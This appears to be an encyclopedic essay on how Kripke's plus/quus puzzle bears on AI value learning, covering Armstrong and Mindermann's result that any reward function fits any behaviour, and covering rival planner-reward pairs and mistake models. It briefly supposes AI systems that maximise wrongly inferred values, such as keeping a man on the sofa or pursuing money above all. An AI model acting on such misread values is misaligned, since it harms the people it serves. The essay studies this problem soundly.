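# Plus, quus and value learning: why a record of behaviour does not fix what a person values

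## The plus and quus puzzle, and the same puzzle about values

The "plus" and "quus" puzzle is a thought experiment in the philosophy of language, published by the American philosopher Saul Kripke in 1982 in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, a book about Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. It seems to show that nothing in a person's past use of a word fixes which rule the person was following. Researchers in AI alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that do what people want, face a similar difficulty in value learning, where a system works out what people value by watching what they do. Many incompatible sets of values fit the same behaviour, much as many incompatible rules fit the same sums. Such questions are usually called "underdetermined", which means that several incompatible answers fit all the evidence allowed.

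### What the sceptic asks

Suppose someone has done a great many sums, all with numbers below 57. (Everyone has a limit of this kind somewhere, and Kripke picks a low one for convenience.) Asked for 68 + 57, this person answers 125. A sceptic now objects that the answer should have been 5. According to the sceptic, the person has always used "plus" for a different operation, quus, which Kripke defines by cases:

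- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57;
- x quus y = 5, otherwise.

Plus and quus give the same answer for every sum the person has ever done. The sceptic questions which of the two operations the person's plus sign stood for, while accepting that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125 regardless of what anyone means by the sign. If the sign stood for quus, then 5 is the answer to "68 + 57" that agrees with past usage.

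Kripke grants that the suggestion is "absolutely wild". But if it is false, some fact about the person must make it false, and the sceptic asks which fact that is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains why this differs from a question about knowledge, such as "how do you know you are not dreaming?" The sceptic allows the person a perfect memory and faultless calculation, and lets them cite any fact, mental or behavioural, as an answer. If they still cannot find a fact that makes it true that they meant plus, the sceptic concludes that there is none. Hannah Ginsborg defends a reading on which the challenge does concern knowledge, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) notes, though Paul Boghossian and others take it to be about what facts there are.

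A good answer must single out addition from quus and from the endlessly many similar rivals. It must also show why the person ought to answer 125, so that answering 125 is more than a guess.

### The answers and the replies

People learn addition from a general instruction rather than a list of sums. They might learn to count x marbles into one heap and y into another, push the heaps together and count the lot. This instruction covers 68 and 57 as well as 2 and 2. The sceptic replies that by "count" the person may have meant *quount*, where quounting gives the usual number unless one of the original heaps held 57 marbles or more, in which case it gives 5. Any instruction that explained "count" would use other words, and the sceptic could question those in the same way. Either the explanations never end, or they end at a rule that nobody could misread. In the second case, we still have to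 explain why nobody could misread it, which is what the sceptic was asking. John McDowell thinks the regress depends on the mistaken assumption that understanding an instruction means interpreting it. He may be right, but we can drop the assumption and still ask what makes 125 the correct reply.

Dispositions look more promising, and they matter most for the rest of this report. A glass that is never dropped is still fragile, because it would break if someone dropped it. Likewise, someone who has never seen 68 + 57 may be disposed to answer 125. On this view, to mean plus is to have dispositions of that kind, so the evidence includes what the person would say as well as what they have said.

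Kripke has three objections. The first is that dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that a person would die before reading them to the end, so the person isn't disposed to give any answer, and the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from addition only for those numbers. Simon Blackburn replied that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even though no glass would survive the trip, so we could likewise say that the adder would go on adding, given the means. Boghossian answers that the glass could break there without first being changed, while the adder might need a brain the size of the universe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that an adder with such a brain would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody concludes from this that the adder has the potential to be world champion.

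The second objection is that people are disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19. The natural description is that this person means plus and gets it wrong. But if people mean whatever function their answers trace out, there is nothing to get wrong: the person means some other function, one that gives 28 here, and computes it perfectly. An obvious repair is to count only answers that people give under good conditions. Jared Warren proposed a version of this in 2020, with conditions that rule out drink, exhaustion and the like, and a requirement that the proportion of wrong answers shrink towards zero as the questions pile up. The trouble is that two different people meet the description. One means plus and answers correctly, and the other means something quus-like and reliably slips into giving the sum. To exclude the second person the conditions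 apparently have to mention what the person means, which is what Warren set out to explain. (Anyone who defines values by what people would want under improved conditions is appealing to idealized dispositions of a similar sort.)

The third objection is that a disposition concerns what someone *will* say, whereas meaning bears on what someone *should* say. Kripke thought that nearly all the other objections reduced to this one, but it is heavily disputed. Anandi Hattiangadi, Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss, among others, deny that meaning by itself implies anything about what someone should say. They can still take the first two objections seriously, because those assume only that some answers are correct and others are not.

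Plus is much simpler than quus, but simplicity alone does not settle which one a person meant. A scientist with two theories that fit the data will usually prefer the simpler one. That preference can pick out the right hypothesis only if there is a fact that makes one of them right, and whether there is such a fact is what is in dispute. Kripke and Crispin Wright add that people do not ordinarily find out what they mean by constructing the best theory of their own past usage. They know it immediately, and it is hard to see how they could if they had to work it out by judging which hypothesis was simpler.

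In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), David Lewis brought back something close to simplicity without the first of these flaws. He argued that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that the things which share them really are alike. Electric charge is a perfectly natural property. Being green is less natural, but much more so than being "grue", a philosopher's invention that applies to things that are green before a certain date and blue afterwards. Lewis claimed that naturalness is part of what *makes* something the content of a word or thought, so an interpreter who prefers natural meanings is not guessing at some independent fact. On this view, if everything about a person fits both plus and quus, the person means plus, because quus is "worse by a disjunction" and so less eligible. Lewis allowed that somebody could mean quus, but they would have to do something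 extra, such as resolving to take up quaddition from tomorrow.

This does supply the missing fact, but it faces three objections. Boghossian sees no obvious notion of naturalness that covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Wright's complaint about self-knowledge seems to apply again, since nobody consults the naturalness of addition before saying what they mean by "plus". Some critics hold that even if naturalness selects addition, it does not explain why anyone *ought* to answer 125. Lewis gets from ambiguous evidence to a single meaning by adding a constraint from outside the person's behaviour and brain.

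Another response is to treat meaning plus by "+" as a basic state, not to be explained in other terms. Kripke called this move desperate because it leaves unexplained how a finite state of a finite mind could cover infinitely many cases. Boghossian is more sympathetic, at least when the view is about thoughts rather than words, and thinks Kripke never refuted it. But the view doesn't help an observer much, because it provides no method for inferring the basic state from a person's behaviour.

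In the solution that Kripke develops on Wittgenstein's behalf, no fact about Jones makes it the case that he means addition. Other people are still entitled to *say* that he does when his answers agree with theirs often enough and his errors look like ordinary slips. Answering 5 to 68 + 57 does not look like an ordinary slip. The practice of saying what people mean is useful because, for example, a customer who wants five apples needs a grocer who counts the same way. A castaway alone since birth has nobody to correct them, so whatever seems right to the castaway is right, and the idea of a mistake no longer applies.

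Blackburn pointed out that communities are finite too. All the sums that everyone will ever do fit both addition and a function that differs from it somewhere beyond the largest of them, and on this account whatever seems right to the whole community is right. Boghossian worries instead that saying there are proper conditions for asserting a sentence already assumes that some uses accord with a rule and others do not, a distinction the sceptic was supposed to have removed.

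Many scholars doubt that any of this is Wittgenstein's view, though the puzzle needs an answer whoever first thought of it. In a 1984 book, Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker rejected both the sceptical argument and the appeal to community. They found it hard to believe that a philosopher who thought scepticism was nonsense would have made a sceptical problem the centre of his work. Kripke himself endorsed neither the argument nor the solution, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* make clear, and presented the argument as it had struck him.

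### From sums to promises

The same puzzle arises for desires. A desire sorts possible events into those that satisfy it and those that do not, just as a rule sorts answers, so the sceptic can ask what makes it a desire for one thing rather than another. Lewis's example is the common desire for a long life. The quus-like rival is a desire for a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case for a life that lasts an even number of weeks. Lewis rejects this rival as he rejects quus, with a presumption in favour of the more natural content.

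Writers on AI have also applied Wittgenstein's and Kripke's arguments to machines. Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, argue that any moral rule people give to a machine is open to endless interpretations, including ones the machine's designers would hate. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, ask whether a language model that adds correctly has learned addition. The puzzle is different when it concerns the person whose values the machine is supposed to learn.

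Suppose Ana has always kept her promises, and everyone she made them to was still alive when she kept them. Then a friend dies after making Ana promise to burn a box of letters, and the friend's children ask her for the letters. "Keep promises" and "keep promises to the living" fit Ana's record equally well, but only the first requires her to burn the letters.

Ana's case has the same structure as quus, except that nobody believes in quus, so we lose nothing by dismissing it as bizarre. But many thoughtful people hold that a promise lapses once there is nobody left to let down, and many hold that it does not, so ignoring bizarre hypotheses rules out neither of Ana's possible values. "Keep promises" is simpler by three words, but that is a poor reason to conclude that it is what Ana values. Lewis's presumption would probably favour it too, but only slightly, because being alive is about as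 natural as everyday properties get. Lewis also wants interpreters to favour attitudes that would be reasonable in someone who had lived the subject's life, but this does not decide between the two values, since both would be reasonable in someone who had lived Ana's.

The appeal to community works less well for values than it did for sums. A person who answers 5 has made a mistake by everybody's standards. But if Ana's neighbours all keep their promises to the dead and Ana does not, it hardly follows that she has misapplied her own values, since she may just have different ones.

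Asking Ana about her values would not settle every case. Even if she has always told herself "I keep my promises", that sentence does not cover the letters any more clearly than her record does. An observer could ask her about the letters directly, and her answer would settle that case if she is sincere and right about herself. It would not settle whether she values keeping a promise to a friend who is in a permanent coma, or to one who has forgotten asking for it.

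The sceptic's distinction between the facts and our knowledge of them has practical consequences for value learning. Ana may have a firm attitude to promises to the dead that she has never had occasion to show. Then there is a fact about what she values, but the observer lacks the evidence to know it. Or she may never have settled the matter, in which case her past holds no answer, because there is none until she makes up her mind. A system that learns only from her record can't get the answer in either case. So one can think Kripke's sceptic is wrong about meaning and still accept that value learning has a problem.

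De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, describes a related problem, the value generalization problem, which is that people care about far more than their behaviour shows. Someone who has never met a scorpion may still not want one in the bedroom. De Font-Reaulx is optimistic because values are connected as means and ends. A system that has learned that a person values health can infer their attitude to scorpions without observing it. This seems right about scorpions, but applying it to Ana requires knowing why she keeps promises. If she does so because she wants people to be able to rely on her, that reason doesn't apply here, since her friend can no longer rely on anyone, but if she does so because she gave her word, it still applies. Her record fits both motives, so the same problem arises when the system tries to infer her motive.

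### Two questions

AI researchers use more exact terms for this. A *policy* specifies what an agent would do in every situation, including situations it never meets. A *reward function* assigns numbers to actions in situations, and researchers use it to represent what an agent values. *Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. (Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds behaviour that scores well on it.) One reward function for Ana gives 1 to keeping any promise and −1 to breaking it. Another does the same when the person she made the promise to is alive, but gives 0 to both actions if that person has died. Her record so far gives a system no reason to prefer either function.

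The first question is how to extend a finite record to new cases, and the original plus and quus puzzle is a question of this kind. Suppose we had a complete answer and knew Ana's entire policy, including that she would hand the letters over. We would still not know what she values. She may think that promises to the dead do not bind. Or she may think that they do, give in because the children are standing in front of her, and feel ashamed of it for years. Her shame might show in other things she does, but somebody would still have to decide whether it expresses her values or is itself a mistake, left over from her upbringing, that she would be better off without. The second question is therefore how to divide completely known behaviour into values and mistakes. Further experiments on Ana cannot help answer it, because a complete policy already contains the result of every experiment. The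 same question arises on a small scale in Kripke's discussion of a person who forgets to carry, whose answers could be faulty addition or the correct values of another function.

Mistaken beliefs raise the same difficulty. De Font-Reaulx describes a shopper who takes a can of anchovies off the shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and misjudge what is in the can. Watching what he does when he opens it would usually settle the question, but Lewis showed that in some cases no behaviour would. A person can be described by two assignments of numbers to possible worlds, one for how probable the person thinks each world is and one for how desirable. The description fits if, whatever evidence the person receives, the behaviour that follows ranks at least as high as any alternative by those numbers. Suppose Ana sees and does exactly the same things in two worlds, which differ only in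 whether some strangers she will never hear of are thriving or in agony.

| | Probability | Desirability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers thrive | 0.3 | 10 | 3 |
| Strangers suffer | 0.1 | −10 | −1 |

The numbers are only for illustration. Together the two worlds have a probability of 0.4 and add 2 to the expected desirability of whatever Ana does in them. If we swap the two rows of numbers, the suffering world gets 0.3 and 10 and the thriving world gets 0.1 and −10, but the total probability and the contribution stay the same. Any evidence that rules out one of the worlds also rules out the other, so every choice in every situation ranks as it did before. But the second description is of someone who thinks the strangers are probably suffering and is glad of it.

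Lewis's swap offsets a change in Ana's desires with a change in her beliefs, and keeps her perfectly rational. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that if her rationality can vary too, any reward function can be made to fit her policy.

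## Armstrong and Mindermann's result: any values fit the same behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) start their proof by supposing that an AI knows a person's entire policy and exactly how the world responds to each action. This is far more than any real observer could know. It settles the question that quus raises, so the only remaining question is how to divide the behaviour into values and mistakes.

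Armstrong and Mindermann describe the person as a reward function R, with values between −1 and 1, and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A perfectly rational planner turns R into the policy that earns the most reward, while a procrastinator's planner turns the same R into a policy that puts off most of the work. A planner-reward pair (p, R) is *compatible* with a policy π if p(R) = π. The AI knows π and has to find the pair that describes the person correctly.

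### Any reward function fits any policy

Theorem 1 states that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for every R, so knowing the whole policy does not rule out any reward function.

An AI that cannot identify R might still hope to find a cautious plan that does tolerably well whatever R is. Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved in 2017, for a setting where an AI sees a corrupted version of its reward, that there is a limit to how well this can work, and Armstrong and Mindermann carry the result over. Write V(π, R) for the total reward that a policy π can expect by R, and V*(R) for the most that any policy can expect. The regret of π is the difference, Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R). Then for every policy π that the AI might follow:

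max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × (max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R))

Whatever the AI does, its choice has a regret under some reward function that is at least half the largest regret any choice could have under any reward function. This is because every reward function R has a negative, −R. If the best and worst possible totals by R are b and w, a plan that earns v by R has a regret of b − v by R and v − w by −R. These regrets add up to b − w, so at least one of them is at least half of that. Choosing the R with the largest b − w gives the bound.

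Researchers already knew that inverse reinforcement learning was ambiguous in two milder ways. The first is harmless, because adding a constant to a reward function, or multiplying it by a positive number, changes neither which behaviour is best nor the person's order of preference. The second comes from observing the person in too few environments. A woman who walks to work past a bakery may like the bakery or may like the shortest route, and we could find out by moving the bakery. Both points assume that she acts optimally. Without that assumption, even her behaviour in every possible environment would not show what she values, because if she ignores the bakery after it moves, she may still love it but keep to her old route out of habit.

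### The man who exercises in the morning

Suppose a man exercises every morning and rests every evening, though he could do either each time. On a plausible reading, he values exercise at 1 per session and rest at 0, but his willpower runs out by the evening. Under this reading's planner, he chooses the more valuable action in the morning and rests in the evening whatever the rewards are.

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three *degenerate pairs* that fit any policy, and so fit his:

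- The indifferent planner outputs his policy for every reward function, and its partner is a reward of 0 for everything. On this reading he wants nothing, and behaves as he does regardless.
- The greedy planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Its partner gives 1 to whatever his policy does and 0 to anything else, so he wants to do exactly what he does.
- The anti-greedy planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and its partner is the previous reward function with the sign reversed. Here he wants the opposite of everything he does and fails every time.

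Negating both the planner and the reward function in the plausible pair gives another rival. The negated planner −p treats any reward function R as p would treat −R, so −p(R) = p(−R). Given −R, it therefore produces the original policy, −p(−R) = p(R). On this interpretation, the man hates exercise, perversely makes himself do it every morning, and collapses on the sofa every evening.

Suppose an AI takes over planning his day and maximises one of these reward functions. If the plausible reading is correct, the results are as follows.

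| Pair the AI adopts | What the AI arranges | Score by the plausible reward |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Exercise twice | 2 |
| Indifferent, zero reward | Anything at all | 0 to 2 |
| Greedy | Exercise in the morning, rest in the evening | 1 |
| Anti-greedy | Rest in the morning, exercise in the evening | 1 |
| Plausible, both signs reversed | Rest twice | 0 |

The greedy pair looks plausible here, since many people like to rest in the evening. It looks much less plausible when applied to his whole life, because it then implies that the man meant to lose his keys and marry the wrong person.

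### Why simplicity does not help

People usually choose between theories that fit the same data by Occam's razor, which favours the simplest. Kripke's sceptic would reply that simplicity can pick out the right answer only if there is one, but suppose there is. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object, and show that the degenerate pairs are very simple by this measure.

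Adding one line to the shortest program for any compatible pair, to apply the planner to the reward function, gives a program for the policy. A few more lines turn this into a program for the greedy pair, by defining a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and a planner that picks the action with the highest reward. The greedy pair's complexity therefore exceeds that of the simplest compatible pair by at most a constant c, the length of the added lines. The same bound holds for the other two degenerate pairs (Proposition 7). Reversing the signs takes one short step from the plausible pair to its negative, or back, so their complexities also differ by at most c (Proposition 8).

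Both propositions require a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one that can express these extra steps briefly. Someone could design a language in which the program for the plausible pair is "0" and the program for every other pair is very long. The plausible pair would then be the simplest, but only because the designer had made it so. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, and Armstrong and Mindermann leave it to intuition how small c has to be.

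The size of c matters because a simplicity prior typically halves the probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit of length. A pair that is only 20 bits longer than its rival starts out about a million times less probable, so a pair can be "nearly as simple" and still much less likely. One NIPS 2018 reviewer complained that a draft of the paper put no upper limit on the constant in its simplicity result. The same reviewer thought that this result was the real contribution and that the regret bound added little to the work of Everitt and colleagues.

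The objection is weaker against reversed signs, because replacing "pick the maximum" with "pick the minimum" in the planner and negating the reward function hardly changes the length of either program.

Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that a measure that also counts running time would not exclude any of the three degenerate pairs, provided the planner can read the reward function's source code. The indifferent planner ignores its reward function, so it runs about as fast as the policy itself. The greedy planner is slow if it has to run the man's whole policy once for every action it considers. But if it can read the source code, it can find the policy inside the reward function and run it only once, which can make it nearly as fast. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs as they stand, but not a mixture that is indifferent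 in some situations and greedy in others.

All this shows that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann also claim, in Conjecture 9, that the plausible pair is *not* close to the simplest, for which they have arguments but no proof. One argument is that a plausible pair has to specify every bias in detail. In an experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also point out that people disagree about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument, so any division into values and mistakes involves many choices that the policy does not determine. Finally, people have looked for a simple way to make the division for a very long time and have not found one.

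In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, Armstrong later argued more briefly that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than their policy does. His *toy model of preference bias and extra information* has a man bidding for chocolate. He bids €40 for milk and €30 for dark, and adds or subtracts €10 if the auctioneer has just mentioned the number 60 or 0. He may prefer milk and be swayed by irrelevant numbers, or he may prefer milk and enjoy naming numbers close to those he has just heard, which is a taste and not a bias. Or he may prefer dark, but bid €10 more for anything described as "sweet" and €10 less for anything described as "sour". Armstrong finds six pairs of preferences and biases that produce identical bids, so choosing between them takes about two and a half bits of information that the bids do not contain. All six are recognisably human,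 so banning the degenerate pairs by name would not be enough.

### Kokotajlo's objection

In 2019 the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo objected that the plausible pair might be the simplest way to generate the policy. Perhaps people behave as they do because they want things and pursue them imperfectly. The shortest program for the greedy pair would then have to compute the plausible pair first to get the policy, so it would be slightly longer. A search that tried the shortest programs first would find the plausible pair before any of the degenerate ones. The plausible pair's complexity doesn't rule this out, because the policy is also very complex.

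He also argued that the same reasoning would make Occam's razor fail in physics. The laws of nature and the initial conditions together produce the history of the universe, much as a planner and a reward function produce a policy. A degenerate alternative has empty initial conditions and a single law that lists everything that ever happens. This alternative is nearly as simple as the true theory, since the list can be generated from the true theory. Physicists have not finished their search either, yet few people conclude that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature.

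Armstrong replied by pointing to biases. The plausible pair lets one calculate a large, complicated table of how far the man falls short of his own values in every situation. For the greedy pair, every entry in the table is zero. A program that produces both the policy and the complicated table should be longer than one that produces the policy alone, just as a compressed file of two pictures is usually larger than a file of one. Kokotajlo answered that this assumes the conclusion, because if the shortest program for the policy already computes it from the plausible pair, producing the table as well takes very little extra code. Armstrong granted that this was possible, but said that nobody has found a simple way to get from the policy to the biases, which he took as evidence against it.

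Kokotajlo seems right about the logic, and Conjecture 9 remains a conjecture. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, gave a better reason to believe it. He said he would be astonished if a reward function in people's heads drove their behaviour. If none does, there is little reason to expect the shortest program for that behaviour to contain a reward function. Kokotajlo partly agreed. He expected the simplest account of a person to have many components, and he expected people to argue over which of them an AI should serve and which it should improve on. So he suspected that Occam's razor was insufficient after all, though not for the paper's reasons.

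The reversal of signs does not depend on the conjecture. Kokotajlo objected that if we cannot use simplicity to choose between a pair and its negative, we should not be able to use it in any other field either, since every theory has an inverted version. Theories in physics do have such versions. We could call the electron's charge positive and the proton's negative, adjust the equations to match, and predict the same results. That change would harm nobody, but an AI that reversed the man's values would keep him on the sofa.

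Armstrong's *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts theories of physics with theories of preferences. It imagines a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. The angel theory is silly, but an engineer could use it as well as general relativity because the two make the same predictions. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also make identical predictions, but an AI that maximised one would do very different things from an AI that maximised the other.

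Kokotajlo answered that scientists also want to know what *would* have happened, such as whether anyone would have launched a missile if someone had posted the nuclear launch codes on the internet. The theory with the empty beginning implies that history would have gone on exactly as before. But this answer compares a single history with a complete policy, which already covers situations that never arise. The counterpart of a policy in physics would be a complete account of what follows from every possible state of the world, and a degenerate theory built from that account would correctly predict what would have happened with the launch codes. Armstrong replied along these lines, saying that everything physicists are trying to do corresponds to working out the policy, and that dividing the policy into values and mistakes is a further step.

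### Normative assumptions

Suppose the man says every evening, from the sofa, that he ought to be at the gym. His saying so is part of his policy, and the greedy pair accounts for it by giving him a reward of 1 for saying it. Most of us would take the remark as good evidence for the plausible reading, but to use it that way, the AI needs an assumption such as "people who complain about their own laziness usually mean it". Armstrong and Mindermann call this a *normative assumption*, because it concerns what counts as a value or a mistake and observation alone cannot supply it. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so they must already share many such assumptions. Armstrong later built a research agenda around finding suitable ones.

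Some experiments show how such assumptions affect the results. In an interview with Filan (2020), Shah described training a neural network to learn a planner and a reward function together from simulated behaviour. With no added assumptions, the two reproduced the behaviour, but optimising the learned reward earned about zero on average, the same as optimising a random reward function. Shah's team got better results by initialising the planner as nearly optimal, which makes it unlikely to end up with its signs reversed. They also tried giving the system the true rewards for half of the tasks, so that it could learn the planner from those and apply it to the rest. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, accept the 2018 result and infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples where the rewards are known. This can work well for robots with assigned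 tasks, but to learn a person's values this way, somebody would first have to know the correct values for the examples.

Armstrong and Mindermann present their result as an instance of David Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", and do not cite Kripke. Hume's principle is that no description of how things are implies how they should be without some further assumption. The result fits this principle only loosely, because "this man values exercise" is still a description of him and does not imply that he should exercise. The principle applies better to the judgement that resting in the evening is a *mistake*, since that judges the man by a standard he may not meet.

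Kripke's objection about people who forget to carry is closer to this result, because in both cases a complete set of dispositions does not settle what counts as a mistake. But Kripke's sceptic also accepts facts about the mind as evidence, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann allow only behaviour. An appendix to their paper uses the example of a poker player to suggest that the algorithm behind a choice might reveal its purpose. Their theorem is therefore compatible with there being a fact about what a person values that their behaviour does not reveal.

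## Learning all of a person's values from behaviour

Someone could accept Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem and still hope that a system could learn a person's values well enough, given plenty of data and some sensible assumptions. Rohin Shah examined this hope in *Value Learning*, a sequence of posts by several researchers that he began publishing in 2018. The first part is about *ambitious value learning*, which means learning from human behaviour a utility function good enough for a far more capable AI to maximise. (A utility function does the same job as a reward function here, but it can score whole histories as well as single actions.)

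Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* presents learning all of a person's values from behaviour as an answer to the "specification problem", which is to define the behaviour we would want from an AI. A solution does not have to be practical to compute. Shah therefore assumes that the system has unlimited computing power and data, including what a person would do in any simulated world if given false memories of their life so far. If the approach fails even under these assumptions, faster computers will not fix it.

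Wei Dai, commenting on the post, objected that someone with different memories in a simulated life may be a different person with different values, so what they do across many such lives might not fit any single utility function. Shah suggested keeping the person's real memories and simulating only what could happen from now on. But he agreed that the person's values might still depend on which arguments they happened to hear first. For example, if Ana has never decided what she owes the dead, she might reach different conclusions depending on whether she first attends a funeral or reads a philosophy book.

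### Why copying people is not enough

With this much data, a system could copy a person perfectly. The copy might be useful, since it could work quickly and never get tired, but a perfect copy of the man who exercises in the morning would also spend every evening on the sofa. In *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, Shah argues that people will not settle for copies, because doing better than a human is profitable, and if no safe method can do it they will probably use an unsafe one. To do better than the man, a system has to treat his evenings on the sofa as a mistake. This requires a *mistake model*, an account of when and how a person's actions fail to serve the person's values.

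Paul Christiano had already isolated this difficulty in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagined having a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and unlimited computing power to study it. The task is to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation" to what the person wants. The problem is "easy" because there is nothing left to observe, but Christiano thought researchers had made very little progress on it.

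Machine learning usually improves a model by making its predictions more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of a person only copies that person. To do better than the person, a system needs a model of the person's mistakes, which determines which parts of the behaviour to disregard. Predictive accuracy cannot be used to train this mistake model, because no entry in the lookup table of the person's behaviour is labelled as a mistake.

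The models of human error that researchers were using were little more than random noise around the best choice. Christiano thought this was good enough for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. Human decisions come from a mess of interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. People do not mean reproductive success when they talk about their values, even though it may be the most principled answer to what the brain is optimising.

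Shah concluded that learning all of a person's values in this way would be hard, and that it is "probably not what we should be aiming for". Making the AI unsure which utility function is right does not help much. Once it has learned all it can, it will maximise the average of the remaining candidates, which is again a single utility function. Later parts of the sequence question whether an advanced AI has to maximise a utility function at all, and consider systems that learn what people want in one domain at a time or that follow human norms.

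Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reach a similar position because they doubt that there is a complete utility function to learn. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and cannot always put those values on one scale. They would therefore limit reward learning to narrow tasks. But even a narrow system needs a model of the person's mistakes. If it asks the man at seven in the evening whether he would like to go to the gym, it has to decide how much weight to give his "no".

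### Looking inside the agent

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows only behaviour as evidence, so an obvious response is to look at what produces the behaviour. Armstrong, in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, describes an agent so simple that we can know its whole algorithm. It has two buttons and keeps pressing the first. An outsider has a third button, X. Whenever the outsider presses X, the agent switches to its other button, and after a large number of turns it shuts down. At least three reward functions fit:

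- The agent values presses of the first button, and X interferes with it, like coercive brain surgery.
- It values presses of the second button, and X frees it from something like an annoying social obligation.
- X changes which button it enjoys pressing, and the agent is fully rational throughout.

Knowing everything about how this agent works doesn't help us choose between the readings. One commenter objected that Armstrong had simplified the problem so much that nobody could solve it. With a real organism, the commenter argued, we could check whether pressing X reduces its evolutionary fitness, and if so, we should prefer the first reading. But this treats evolutionary fitness as the organism's own standard, and by that standard a woman who decides not to have children has been damaged. The commenter is right that the agent is very simple, though. It has no beliefs or plans, so it is not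 surprising that nothing inside it favours one reading.

Armstrong's *Poker example*, which Xavier O'Rourke devised, has a more lifelike agent. Alice is in the last round of a hand against Bob. She has four tens and can lose only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards, but he has been playing very confidently. She can call or fold. She may want to win money, or she may want to take Bob home and think he will be more receptive if he wins.

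| | Alice expects to win | Alice expects to lose |
|---|---|---|
| She wants the money | Call | Fold |
| She wants Bob to win | Fold | Call |

Each action fits two combinations of belief and desire, much as in Lewis's swap. Watching her play other hands may not help, because she could have played hard all evening to make Bob's final victory sweeter. Asking her may not help either, since people are often not fully honest about their sexual interests and poker strategy. Armstrong accepts that her aim would probably become clearer if she had more actions to choose from, but replies that a more realistic case would also have to include more beliefs and motives.

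Now suppose we can read the program that Alice runs, as in Armstrong's *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II*:

P_win = a × h₁(her cards, the board) + (1 − a) × h₂(Bob's behaviour)

Alice calls if P_win is above 0.55 and folds otherwise. The number *a* sets how much weight she gives to the cards and how much to Bob's manner. This rule looks like a program for winning, and if she called when P_win was *below* 0.55, it would look like a program for losing. So the code seems to distinguish between players whose actions are the same.

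But it does so only if P_win is her estimate of the chance of winning. The first heuristic, h₁, rises as her cards improve, so there is little doubt about what it measures. We know only that h₂ varies with how confident Bob looks. Suppose that a is 0 and Alice folds because Bob looks confident. She may think he has a good hand and want to save her money, or she may think he is bluffing, expect to win if she calls, and fold in order to lose. The name "P_win" doesn't show which is true, because it is only the programmer's label, and neurons have no such labels.

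This is close to Kripke's puzzle, since we are asking what makes something inside Alice stand for one thing and not another. Armstrong answers that it depends on how the heuristic is connected to the world. If h₂ changes in the right direction whenever Bob turns over his cards, we have good reason to think it estimates the strength of his hand. Armstrong expects that when a mind is complicated and deals well with its surroundings, only a few interpretations of it will make sense.

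That is plausible for beliefs, because new evidence keeps correcting them. If we know what Alice believes about Bob's hand, we can also work out from her action what she wants from this hand. But we do not know whether wanting Bob is a mistake. She may regret it in the morning, and inspecting h₂ would not tell us whether to go by what she wants now or what she would want then.

### A few obvious constraints

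Some commenters on Armstrong's post about the three buttons thought he had made too much of the need for assumptions, because we all have plenty to offer. One had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich rather than injure themselves. This single choice counts against the anti-greedy pair and the plausible pair with its signs reversed, since both imply that the commenter would have preferred self-injury. The commenter suggested collecting many examples of what people do and avoid, and using machine learning to find a reward function that fits them.

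Armstrong replied that it is easy to exclude particular reward functions, but that many of those left will be simpler than the right one. He argued that excluding them all would take so much information that we would in effect be writing out the person's values by hand. The commenter answered that each test excludes a large class of reward functions. By the end they agreed that a few obvious constraints rule out a great deal, but disagreed about whether the remaining reward functions would be safe.

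The kitchen test doesn't exclude one bad candidate, the greedy pair. This pair gives a reward of 1 to making the sandwich because that is what the commenter did, and it will pass every other test of this kind for the same reason. Examples of what people do can exclude a wish to be stabbed, but not the view that the man wants to spend his evenings on the sofa. To exclude that view, we need examples of people doing what they did *not* want to do, and somebody has to identify those examples.

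Another commenter proposed requiring a simple reward function and a planner that is good at achieving it. This counts against the greedy pair, whose reward function encodes the whole policy. But the commenter noticed that the requirement tends to pick out simple things that people pursue for the sake of something else. An AI might conclude, for example, that people value money above everything.

Shah worried about any rule that people must be better than chance at getting what they value. Human activity may be making some terrible future more likely than random behaviour would, through effects nobody understands yet. An AI that relied on the rule would infer that people want that future.

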